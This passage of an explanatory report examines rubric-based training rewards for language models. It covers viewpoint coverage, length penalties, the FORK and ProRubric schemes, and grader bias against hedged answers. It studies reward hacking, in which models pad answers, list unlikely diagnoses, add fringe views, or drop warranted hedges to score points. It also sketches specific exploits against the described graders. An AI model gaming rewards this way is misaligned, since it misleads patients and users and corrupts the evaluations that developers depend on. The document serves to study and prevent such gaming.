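Basic coverage gives 0.83 to an answer that leaves out what most people think. Weighting coverage by popularity corrects that, but only validity deducts anything for the four invented views. Under either version of coverage, the long answer has the same advantage as the list of fourteen diagnoses.

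Equal weighting also makes the score depend on how finely someone divides the views. If the researchers had split the mixed position into two, an answer covering the majority view and both halves would score 3 out of 7, or 0.43, up from 0.33. The weighted score would stay at 0.66. The survey makes the same point about systems that combine the outputs of several models, where splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if no views change.

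Popularity is a poor way to weight answers to questions of fact. If most people are wrong about something, a score weighted by popularity gives the largest reward for repeating the error. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing questions that are about values and don't depend on recalling facts.

### Paying a model to find more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used coverage of viewpoints as a training reward. The model writes a list of perspectives, and a program compares each one with a reference list. In a simple version of this matching, several sentences could match the same reference view because they shared its wording or repeated phrases from the question. The researchers therefore allowed each sentence and each reference view to match only once, and only if each was the other's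 closest match. They also rewarded the share of listed perspectives that were distinct and deducted points for near-identical lines.

Training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on a test of how well its answers matched reference views. Before training, the model averaged 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 46.7 without that request.

The new rules discourage duplicates but not fringe views. An answer with five distinct perspectives has a uniqueness score of 1, and adding a sixth keeps the score at 1 if it differs from the others, even if nobody believes it. The model doesn't have access to the reference list, so it can add the sixth without penalty in case it matches a perspective on the list.

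The reference lists add to this pressure. They began as machine-generated perspectives that people had reviewed, and the researchers then used a language model to make sure every situation had at least five. In a situation with only two serious sides, the model would therefore be rewarded for finding three more. The coverage reward also depends only on the list of perspectives, while the user reads a separate summary. The model could give a minor view most of the summary without losing any of that reward.

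An answer can mention a view without giving it due weight. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measures both whether models mention the values at stake in clinical decisions and how much they emphasize them. When the researchers weighted the values by physicians' preferences, the models' average score for mentioning them was 0.85 out of 1. A model could earn that score and still rank the values quite differently from a physician, so the separate measure of emphasis is useful.

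### Asking the people who hold the views

Another way to discourage token mentions is to ask the people concerned whether an answer represents them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,208 Americans to each write their view on three of 60 questions. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented that view, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a view as covered only if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

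By this standard the eight models did poorly, covering 39% of the viewpoints on average. When viewpoints were weighted by popularity, the average score was 0.48. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, and only one model beat that. Even the best results from all eight combined covered only 69% of the viewpoints. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

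Ratings like these are harder to earn with a passing mention, but people in the study rated only how an answer treated their own view, not whether it gave another group too much space. A model trained on such ratings might learn to write a long, flattering paragraph for every group, including groups whose factual beliefs are wrong.

The study also compared its pluralism scores with separate ratings of political slant for seven of the models. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted to users (a correlation of −0.41 between pluralism and perceived neutrality). Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral by leaving out most views. This explanation is plausible, but with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

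### When the balance should change

A balanced answer should change when the evidence changes, but it shouldn't change just because the user has revealed a political opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with claims from real online discussions and finds that the answers cover fewer viewpoints once the user's belief is known. OpenAI found little bias when questions were worded neutrally or with only a slight slant, but moderate bias when the wording was emotionally charged. Strongly liberal wording affected the answers more than strongly conservative wording did.

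These experiments concern models that say too little about the other side. Direct tests for false balance, where a model says too much about it, seem scarce. A researcher could adapt Koehler's experiment by giving a model the number of experts on each side of an unfamiliar issue, varying the split from 50–50 to 97–3, and measuring how much of the answer goes to the minority. At least on questions of fact, that share should shrink as the consensus grows. If it stayed near half at every split, the balance would come from a habitual format.

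### Should a model share its view?

Even if a model described every side perfectly, a user might still ask which side it favours. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to avoid taking sides by default on contested political questions, and both cite the user's independence as a reason. Anthropic argues that a model which favours one side, even subtly, fails to help people form their own judgements. OpenAI calls forming opinions a core part of human autonomy. Some evidence also suggests that users like neutrality. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers, which more users trusted, though this doesn't show that the answers were more accurate or more useful.

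Critics reply that holding back can be a way to evade the question. In one of OpenAI's approved answers, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, and the model says it has no opinion, offers to present some perspectives and asks why the user wants to know. A user who wanted help thinking about the issue has so far received none. OpenAI acknowledges that refusing to discuss a polarising topic amounts to an agenda, because it favours the status quo. It also acknowledges that its principle may be controversial, because the model may stay neutral on things that some people consider wrong.

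Neutral description also involves choices. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* argues that it is naive or disingenuous to think a model can supply "important context" without controversy. For example, readers will see rent control differently depending on whether an answer opens with tenants facing eviction or with a shortage of new homes, even if it later covers both.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* distinguishes two reasons people might change their political preference after talking to a chatbot. They may have heard a better argument, which would be legitimate, or the chatbot may have left out important information, which would not. The change alone therefore doesn't prove bias. On this account, a model could state a view without manipulating anyone, as long as it gave its reasons and the best objections.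 Someone who thinks models shouldn't state opinions on contested questions could answer that many users may adopt a confident model's opinion without examining the reasons, and that the same model talks to millions of people.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because much of what users want doesn't require the model to choose between values. Asked about the minimum wage, a model can say that a small rise would probably cost few jobs in a particular region, if the evidence supports that, and that someone who cares most about the incomes of low-paid workers would then have good reason to favour the rise. It can also explain why someone else might oppose it. This answer takes a position on the facts and leaves the user to choose between the values. The remaining dispute is whether the model should also say which values it would choose.

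### Who decides what is settled

Any rule against false balance gives power to whoever decides which questions are settled. For OpenAI's models, the company largely makes that decision. In its account of how it writes the Model Spec, OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes, that staff from many departments approve the final text, and that public feedback has led to many revisions. Users can override the default of objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction, so that those who change the model's stance know they have done so. OpenAI also promises not to intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden instructions in ChatGPT.

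Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against what it called "woke AI". Political pressure of this kind gives a company a reason unrelated to the evidence to treat a settled question as open, or an open one as settled.

Surveys are an alternative, and they suit questions of value better than questions of fact. A poll can show which views on gun control Americans hold, though a poll in Japan would produce a different list. Public polls can't show whether a vaccine is safe. A count of expert opinion is a better guide to that, although experts are sometimes wrong and someone has to decide who counts as an expert.

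Rubric writers face the same decision on a smaller scale. They classify a question as open when they require several perspectives and as settled when they require a single answer. That classification can become outdated. A rubric written in 1990 might reasonably have rewarded an answer for presenting two explanations of global warming, but a model trained on it in 2001 would have earned the same points for false balance.

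## Criteria and scoring rules that try to separate the two

Stopping a checklist from rewarding surplus content in general is harder than correcting an outdated criterion when the evidence changes. Researchers have tried to solve this with extra criteria, penalties for length, bans on hedging and new ways of combining the verdicts. Each can also lower the score of some honest answers.

### Criteria against padding

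The original rubrics by Gunjal and colleagues already had weights and pitfall items. The researchers also wanted each item to be gradable in isolation. This makes each verdict simpler, but separate items don't easily capture ranking and proportion, which depend on how the parts of an answer relate to one another.

In one experiment, Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to every rubric, each covering the whole answer. One required every part of the answer to be necessary, with "nothing repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough". The other required every claim to be correct and supported. After training on medical prompts, the model's answers still averaged 8,457 characters, not much shorter than with the unchanged rubrics. A judge without a rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one only 4.3% of the time, up from 3.1% with the unchanged rubrics.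 On science prompts, the two criteria raised this win rate from 38.6% to 42.5%.

The medical model also became worse at meeting the test rubrics' absence-based criteria, which require a response to avoid something. It met 34.0% of them, compared with 37.2% for the model trained without the general criteria and 40.4% for the untrained model.

One likely reason is that "every part is needed" is scored pass or fail for the whole answer. An answer loses the point at its first unnecessary sentence, and fifty more don't lower its score further. If every answer the model generates for a prompt contains some padding, they all fail, and the criterion has no effect because training only compares those answers with one another. In the chest-pain example, this criterion would raise Answer A to 8 points out of 11 and leave Answer B at 8, removing B's lead. But an answer that ranked all fourteen conditions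 would still beat both, with 9.

Heavier weights did little better. In another run, Ryu and colleagues had the grader raise the weight of each absence-based criterion until the penalty for breaking it was at least as large as what the answer could gain by meeting more presence-based ones. Answers still averaged 9,106 characters, and the win rate was 8.5%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a different scheme that tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting or duplicate items, and deducted points for needless tests. Appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria outside the training rubrics, was 25.3, compared with 26.0 under the ordinary weights. A heavier weight can only discourage faults that some criterion already describes, and no criterion describes most padding.

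A method called OnlineRubrics writes new criteria at every training step by comparing the current model's answers with those of the untrained model. It had the highest win rates of the coverage-based rewards that Ryu and colleagues tested, at 10.6% on their medical prompts and 22.1% on HealthBench, where the standard coverage reward won 7.1%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that one general criterion did help: a requirement to answer what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with no loss of coverage. The criterion carried between a fifth and a half as much weight as all the others combined, which may explain part of its success.

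The criterion also failed many answers that deserved to pass. The training grader marked 54% of the untrained model's answers as breaking it, but another model reviewed a sample of those verdicts and found 52% unwarranted. If the sample was representative, more than a quarter of the untrained model's answers were failed without good reason. The criterion responded mostly to added text. Inserting checklist terms into the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%.

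### Charging for length

A more direct approach is to deduct points for every extra character. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of 525 cases drawn from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, uses this adjustment:

$$s_{\text{adj}}=s-0.0000294\,(\ell-2000)$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. A 4,400-character answer loses about 7 points on a 100-point scale, whether the extra text repeats earlier advice or contains a warning the patient needs. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

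Zhao and colleagues chose such a rate by measuring how much scores rose with length. The rise was about 5.8 points per 1,000 characters, so they set the penalty to the same amount, about twice the HealthBench Professional rate. The penalty started from the median length of ten models' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for one set of cases. At this rate, writing more no longer raises the score on average. But that average includes both useful additions and padding, and the penalty applies equally to both.

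Adjusting scores for answer length makes comparisons between models fairer. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a model given extra medical training scored 10.0 points higher on HealthBench than its starting model, but its answers also grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. After the adjustment, the gain was 4.6 points. The adjusted gain still doesn't show whether the extra 1,800 or so characters were worth reading.

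As a training reward, the HealthBench Professional length penalty would do little to discourage long lists. With ten equally weighted criteria, one criterion is worth 10 points, the same as the penalty for 3,400 characters. Answer B's nine extra conditions might take up 400 characters, so it would lose 1.2 points and still be almost 9 points ahead of Answer A. A much higher penalty rate could reverse the order, but it would penalise needed warnings just as heavily.

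Developers can also tune a system to the adjusted score. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, did this with a medical system of several cooperating models. They told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, to "cut verbosity, never content", and never to drop items such as doses, warning signs and candidate diagnoses. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7.

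The one-point rise is less than the 4.7 points that cutting 1,594 characters should have added at the published rate. If both scores include the adjustment, the answers must have lost about 3.6 points on the rubric itself, so the cuts probably removed some content that the rubric rewarded. The evidence is weak, because the rise is smaller than the score's standard error of about 2.3 points. With a different grader, the paper's results table shows a fall from 67.7 to 65.9, although a footnote describes the change as a rise.

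Cruz and Rey-Blanco also found that their system's answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 47, compared with 68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. They attribute the low scores to missing content. The questions that received short answers may also have been harder to score well on.

### Rules against hedging

Some rubrics penalise hedging and long lists. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, includes the rubrics that a critic model used to judge open-ended answers during training. The rubrics favour brief answers and discourage long lists unless the request requires one. When the user expects a choice, the response should give "a single, well-defined answer". According to the report's limitations section, the rubrics also prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong".

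Answer B would score badly under these rules, and readers would lose little from a ban on "I might be wrong", since that phrase could go with any answer. But a grader that penalizes hedging in general may also penalize "This is probably a muscle strain". The model would then score higher by saying "This is a muscle strain", which has a 45% chance of being false. If the grader expected a single diagnosis for the earlier patient whose fever had fourteen equally likely causes, the model would have to name one with only a 7% chance of being right.

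Moonshot's report warns that the rubrics may favour confident answers to ambiguous questions and discourage cautious answers or ones with several perspectives, so "the model may occasionally overstate certainty". It calls this a potential side effect and doesn't estimate how often it happens. It suggests future versions could treat calibrated uncertainty more carefully.

A narrower rule could penalise only hedges that give the reader neither a likelihood nor a reason. "Many things can cause chest pain" would lose the point, while "probably a strain, because the spot is tender" would keep it. A model could still avoid the penalty by saying "probably" in every answer.

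### Scoring every sentence

Ryu and colleagues designed a reward called FORK to discourage unnecessary sentences. It combines coverage with precision, which they define as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each, leaving out greetings and headings. For each criterion the answer meets, the grader identifies the units responsible and divides one credit equally among them. For example, a sentence that gives the required dose on its own gets the whole credit, but if four sentences give it, each gets a quarter. The grader then sets a minimum credit for that answer, and any unit below it counts as unnecessary. The grader is also instructed to remove later sentences that repeat an earlier point. A separate check decides whether each unit is factually correct.

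The credit $c_i$ of unit $i$ and the precision $P$ of the whole answer are

$$c_i=\sum_j\frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_i\,C_i$$

Here $m_{ji}$ is 1 if unit $i$ helps to meet criterion $j$, and $K_j$ is the number of units that do, with unmet criteria adding nothing. The answer has $n$ units. $N_i$ is 1 if the unit counts as necessary, and $C_i$ is 1 if it is correct. The reward combines precision with the rubric coverage $R$:

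$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, precision and coverage count equally, and a higher $\beta$ gives coverage more weight. The formula gives a low reward if either is low, so a model can't make up for padding by meeting a few more criteria. When the researchers used a simple average of the two instead, precision rose from 53.2% to 55.3%, but coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%.

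The table gives the results on medical prompts, with win rates against the untrained model.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
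| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK ($\beta=1$) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage while avoiding most of the growth in length. For the overall preference row, the grader compared each new answer with one from the untrained model, weighing coverage, correctness and necessity, and the reward depended on which one it chose. This simpler method won almost as often as FORK, and slightly more often than FORK on HealthBench when the researchers used a different judging prompt. FORK's clearer advantage is that its answers met more of the rubric.

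Deriving necessity from the rubric also helped. When the grader instead judged directly whether each sentence was necessary, the win rate was only 44.0%.

The judge's ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 suggest a modest overall improvement over the untrained model, from 4.94 to 5.20. Completeness and safety improved, factual correctness and relevance changed little, and conciseness fell from 5.58 to 4.49. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of broad research questions, a FORK-trained model covered less of the rubric than the coverage-only model (58.9% against 64.4%), although the judge preferred the FORK-trained model's answers far more often.

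In one published example, a user asks whether allergies can cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The model trained on coverage gives an answer, signs off with "Stay well!", and then starts again with more detail. It repeats this until its answer breaks off in the middle of a list of medicines. The FORK-trained model answers once and connects the user's cough to mould and pollen in hot, rainy weather. But it still describes five kinds of medicine and doesn't recommend one to try first.

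### What FORK does to the two chest-pain answers

Suppose Answer A has five sentences, one for each condition and one on urgent care. All five are correct and help meet a criterion, so its precision is 1. With coverage of 0.7, its reward at $\beta=1$ is 0.82. Answer B has fifteen sentences, of which only eight help meet a criterion. Its coverage is 0.8, but its precision is 0.53, so its reward is 0.64. FORK therefore scores A higher, whereas the plain coverage reward was higher for B.

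B could regain the lead by putting all fourteen conditions in one sentence. If the model that splits the answer treated "Possible causes include muscle strain, pleurisy, pneumonia..." as a single unit, B would have two units, both with plenty of credit, so its precision would be 1 and its reward 0.89. The factual check might not prevent this. The grader must reject a sentence if any part is wrong for the user's situation, but each of B's conditions is possible, so the grader could reasonably accept the sentence.

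A more serious problem is that honest warnings lower the reward if the rubric doesn't mention them. Under the instructions for setting the minimum credit, a unit with no credit "is never necessary". If the rubric had no criterion about heart attack, Answer A would have a reward of 0.875. Adding "A heart attack is unlikely, about 2%, but delay could be fatal, so get checked today" would lower it to 0.80, even though the patient needs that sentence. The sentence would not lower the plain coverage reward.

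If the rubric did mention heart attack, the same sentence would raise A's reward from 0.82 to 0.89. A model that can't see the rubric would therefore gain from including the warning only if it expected about 52% or more of such rubrics to mention heart attack. This threshold discourages the model from guessing which two of nine remote conditions are on the list. But it also makes the warning depend on what rubric writers tend to include, when it should depend on the danger to the patient.

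The factual check has a similar effect on statements of probability. Under the instructions, the grader should mark a claim "uncertain" if it can't confirm it, and very specific figures are listed as a common example. "About 2%" might therefore lose credit where "unlikely" would not, although the number is more informative for the patient. The instructions also hold claims with words such as "may" and "often" to the same standard of proof. This stops a model from getting credit for a doubtful claim by hedging it, but a careful statement that a treatment may help could also fail if the evidence is weak.

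### Criteria that must hold together

FORK still adds up the criteria to measure coverage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this summing causes much of the harm, because an answer that misses the most important decision can make up the points on easy items. In one of its examples, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on a sum of criteria replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

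The paper's alternative, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $\tilde w_k$ is their combined weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise.

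Suppose a group of four criteria earns 40 points only if the model meets all four. If the criteria were scored separately, each would be worth 10. In the group, learning to meet the fourth criterion adds only 5 points on average if the model meets each of the other three half the time, independently, but about 29 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. The model therefore gains more by completing a nearly finished group than by meeting the easy criteria in several groups.

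Grouping alone can't discourage faults that no criterion mentions, so each group also has a failure clause. The clause describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that reduces the whole group's score to zero. An answer can offset an ordinary deduction by adding more content, but nothing else in the group can make up for this kind of fault.

The researchers tested these changes with the same edits they had used on the ordinary reward before any training. The figures show how many points each edit added or subtracted.

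| Edit to the answer | Ordinary sum | Groups only | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for naming an item, and ProRubric heavily penalized the needless test. The 2.2-point gain from naming an item under ProRubric is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, which is surprisingly little for a method meant to protect the most important decision. Many of the untrained model's answers may already have been failing the group that contained the recommendation, so deleting it could not lower their scores further.

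The model trained with ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage, compared with 26.0 and 32.1 for the model trained with the ordinary sum. But the untrained model had scored 54.1 for appropriateness, so ProRubric avoided less than two fifths of the drop seen with the ordinary sum. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers met few of the rubric's requirements and scored only 26.6 for coverage. For a patient who needs a clear decision, the ProRubric model may still be worse than the untrained one.

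Length doesn't explain ProRubric's advantage over the ordinary sum, since halving the maximum length had barely helped the ordinary reward. When both trained models were limited to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), a judge that wasn't shown the rubric preferred ProRubric's answers in 83% of the medical comparisons that had a clear winner. Penalising the model for drifting too far from its untrained version can also limit the damage. A strong penalty raised the ordinary reward's appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was then 28.4, so the model had learned little.

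### Why ProRubric falls short

ProRubric still adds the groups together, so a model can offset failing one group by satisfying another. After training with ProRubric, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000. Appropriateness also kept falling during training. In a repeat experiment that tracked 300 prompts, the score fell from 55.8 to 50.3 in the first 50 steps and reached 35.3 by step 300. Under the ordinary reward, it fell to 35.9 by step 50. Two judges working without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved the medical answers. One preferred the untrained model in 33% of decided comparisons and the other in 80%.

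The groups may not be essential. When the grader gave one overall mark for the original checklist, the appropriateness score was 36.7, almost the same as ProRubric's. Putting all the criteria into one rewritten group gave 36.9, and allowing partial credit within groups gave 36.3. In all these versions, the grader never scores criteria separately and adds up the results. On science questions, however, ProRubric improved appropriateness by 7.5 points over the ordinary sum, while keeping the original criteria and changing only how they were combined improved it by at most 3.2.

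Imitation worked better than any of these rewards in medicine. The researchers trained a model to copy example answers, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubrics. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. So the same rubrics did less harm when used to select examples than when used as the reward. But the model scored lower on other measures, including a 5.7-point drop on medical exam questions.

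A published example also shows that failure clauses can encourage extra content. A user who has been in a car accident asks what could be causing pain in the neck and abdomen. ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups, covering emergency advice, possible causes, the expected tests and clear communication. An answer fails the emergency group if it leaves out the advice to avoid eating and drinking, the tests group if it doesn't mention scans of both regions, and the communication group if it doesn't end with a summary repeating the main safety message.

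A short answer that told this user to go to an emergency department at once could therefore lose all the points for emergency advice because it didn't mention food. It would also lose points for omitting a summary, which a three-sentence answer doesn't need. The clause for possible causes is better suited to honest uncertainty, since answers fail it if they give only harmless explanations or state a definite diagnosis.

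ProRubric can also penalise thoroughness that the user wants. On ResearchQA, the model trained with it sometimes left out unusual cases that the model trained with the ordinary reward listed, and its coverage was slightly lower (61.1 against 62.9). The longer list is better for someone who needs every known method in a field.

### A rubric for the chest-pain patient

The sample rubric below applies these lessons to the patient whose chest pain gets worse on breathing in. An answer earns a row's points only if it meets all the requirements in that row and avoids the fault in the last column.

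| Group | Points | The answer must | The group earns nothing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 40 | Name muscle strain as the likeliest cause and leave room for others | It presents another cause as equally likely |
| Ranked alternatives | 30 | Put pleurisy next, then pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, and include heart attack as unlikely but dangerous | It lists a condition without a reason that applies to this patient |
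| Action | 30 | Say when to seek urgent care | Other material buries the advice, or it recommends a needless high-risk test |

Answer A would earn 70 points, missing the points in the middle group because it leaves out heart attack. Answer B would earn at most 30, for its urgent-care advice. Answer A would earn all 100 points if it also included the heart attack warning and a reason for each alternative. Unlike the original checklist, this rubric gives no points for naming unlikely conditions.

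This rubric could still be unfair to a good answer. The patient hasn't said whether the sore spot hurts when pressed, so a doctor might ask about that before naming a cause, but the question alone would earn nothing for commitment. The writer could fix this by accepting either a named cause or a question whose answer could change the ranking. But a model might then learn to earn the points by asking a question every time, without making a judgement.

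A model could also learn a stock reason, such as "This can cause pain when you breathe in", which is true of pleurisy, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and several other conditions. It could attach this reason to all fourteen conditions, put muscle strain first and mention urgent care near the top. If the grader accepted the reasons, this answer would earn 100 points, the same as the improved Answer A. Limiting the list to five conditions would prevent this, but it would be wrong for the patient with fourteen equally likely causes of fever. A model could also avoid the limit by grouping several conditions as "other lung problems".

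The commitment group has a similar weakness. A model could earn the group's 40 points by calling muscle strain the most likely cause of all chest pain, without reading the symptoms, and its answer to this patient wouldn't reveal the habit. Training could discourage this by pairing this patient with the one who feels a heavy pressure when climbing stairs, whose rubric would put a heart problem first. A model with the habit would then earn 40 points for the first patient and none for the second, while a model that used the symptoms could earn 40 for both.

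## Whether graders can see the difference

All of these rewards depend on what a grader can tell from reading an answer. Suppose an answer tells the chest-pain patient, "A heart attack is unlikely, about 2%, but delay could be fatal, so get checked today." A grader with enough medical knowledge could judge from the case whether the patient needs this sentence and whether 2% fits the evidence. But it couldn't tell whether the model wrote the sentence because such sentences earn points, since an honest model could write the same words.

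### What more cases add

A grader can learn much more from several answers than from one. Of the two models described earlier, one mentions pulmonary embolism in 90% of chest-pain cases, whether or not the patient has a clot. The other mentions it for 80% of patients with a clot and 10% of those without. Suppose a grader starts out thinking the two models are equally likely to have written an answer. If the answer mentions embolism and the patient has a clot, the chance that the indiscriminate model wrote it rises only from 50% to 53%. But if one model mentions embolism for three patients without clots, the odds that it is the indiscriminate one become 729 to 1.

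Even then, the grader knows only that the warnings don't follow the evidence, not whether the reward caused them. A grader therefore can't tell from a single answer whether it meets a criterion such as "does not pad the answer to score points". The grader will still return a verdict, probably based on length or the number of bullet points.

### Judging a sentence and judging an answer

Whether a sentence is necessary is easier to judge than why the model wrote it, but still hard for graders. Ryu and colleagues tested five candidate graders on 40 of the untrained model's medical answers before training with FORK, their reward for necessary and correct sentences. They compared each grader's verdicts with the majority verdict of three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5). The table shows the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

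| What the grader judged | Range for the five candidates | Grader chosen for training |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers is better overall | 0.80–0.85 | 0.85 |
| How much credit a necessary sentence must have | 0.68–0.78 | 0.76 |
| Whether an answer meets a criterion | 0.59–0.74 | 0.72 |
| Whether a sentence is correct | 0.35–0.70 | 0.70 |
| Whether a sentence is necessary | 0.35–0.58 | 0.53 |

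If the chosen grader and the majority each marked half the sentences as necessary, a correlation of 0.53 would mean they agreed on about 77% of them, compared with 50% by chance. Forty answers is a small sample, but the gap between the results for overall preference and necessity is wide. If each answer supplied one overall comparison, the weakest candidate's 95% confidence interval for overall preference would run from about 0.65 to 0.89, still above the best result for necessity. However, the standard is the judgments of three other models, so the table shows how much models agree, not whether any of them is right.

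Overall judgements may be more reliable because mistakes about single sentences partly cancel out. For example, suppose a grader classifies sentences as necessary or unnecessary and is right 70% of the time. It compares two answers of 20 sentences, one with 16 necessary sentences and one with 8, and picks the answer in which it counts more necessary sentences. If its mistakes are independent, it will pick the better answer about 86% of the time, counting a tie as half. A bias that affects every sentence, such as a liking for technical terms, wouldn't cancel out.

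Whether a sentence is necessary also depends on the rest of the answer. If an answer gives the same advice about calling an ambulance twice, the patient needs only one copy, but it doesn't matter which. Two graders could agree that the answer repeats itself and still mark different sentences as unnecessary.

FORK avoids some of this difficulty by using the rubric to work out which sentences are necessary. To test the method, Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences from 40 answers, starting with those that FORK marked as unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until they had deleted 40% of the sentences. When they instead deleted sentences that a grader had directly judged unnecessary, coverage fell gradually. But this test, like FORK, relies on the rubric to define what an answer needs.

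### How graders treat uncertain wording

Model graders can recognise hedges. For *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested several models and prompts for rating how decisive a text sounds, and compared the results with people's ratings of 800 texts. Their final choice matched people better than earlier methods did. But a grader can recognise a hedge without being able to tell whether the evidence warrants it, and many graders mark hedges down either way.

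*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether graders treat answers differently when phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" are added without changing the content. The graders only had to judge whether each answer was correct, using a reference answer, so the wording shouldn't have mattered. In one set of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers in plain wording but only 73.7% with a hedge. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged, 88.6% instead of 82.1%. Since most of the answers were correct, its overall accuracy fell from 91% to 76%. The effect varied widely between models. A small Llama model accepted less than half of the hedged correct answers, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of them than of the plain ones.

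With these error rates, training would penalize honesty. For example, the diagnosis of muscle strain has a 55% chance of being right. As the grader, GPT-4o would pass "It's a muscle strain" 59% of the time and "I'm not certain, but it's a muscle strain" 46% of the time. The model would learn to drop the hedge, even though the patient would be better off with it.

The same bias appears in reward models, which developers train on people's choices between answers and then use to score new ones. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models favoured the version with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reported a similar result for models that grade job interviews. Every model tested scored hedged answers lower than confident ones, with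 overall averages of 2.61 and 3.28.

None of this shows that graders penalize warranted hedges, since a hedge on a correct answer may be unnecessary. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence by including wrong answers, where admitting doubt is an improvement. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five reward models they tested scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer also made the models rank it above a wrong one 22.6% less often on average.

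Fein and colleagues then reduced the bias without retraining the models. They compared each model's internal activity for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed the activity along that direction before the model computed its score. The models then preferred plain wording when they could pick out the correct answer and hedged wording when they couldn't. This suggests the reward models had some information about their own uncertainty, which a general bias against hedging had hidden.

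### How people treat uncertain wording and length

The bias may come partly from people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the human choices used to train one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues later tested. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, a small but statistically significant difference. The reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain openings such as "The answer is", 0.82 to confident ones and −1.86 to uncertain ones. It scored these openings without the rest of an answer, which isolates the effect of the wording but is unlike ordinary use.

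The human graders in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* showed almost no such bias, with 87.3% accuracy on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. But they had the correct answer in front of them, so they didn't need to use the wording as a clue. People choosing between two answers without an answer key may treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people also notice fewer factual errors in assertive text.

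A grader that discourages hedging also removes a signal that readers use. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw difficult trivia questions with the opening words of a model's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it opened with either a confident phrase or a plain statement, and looked up the answer about 90% of the time when it opened with an uncertain phrase. Leaving out a hedge therefore had much the same effect as claiming to be certain.

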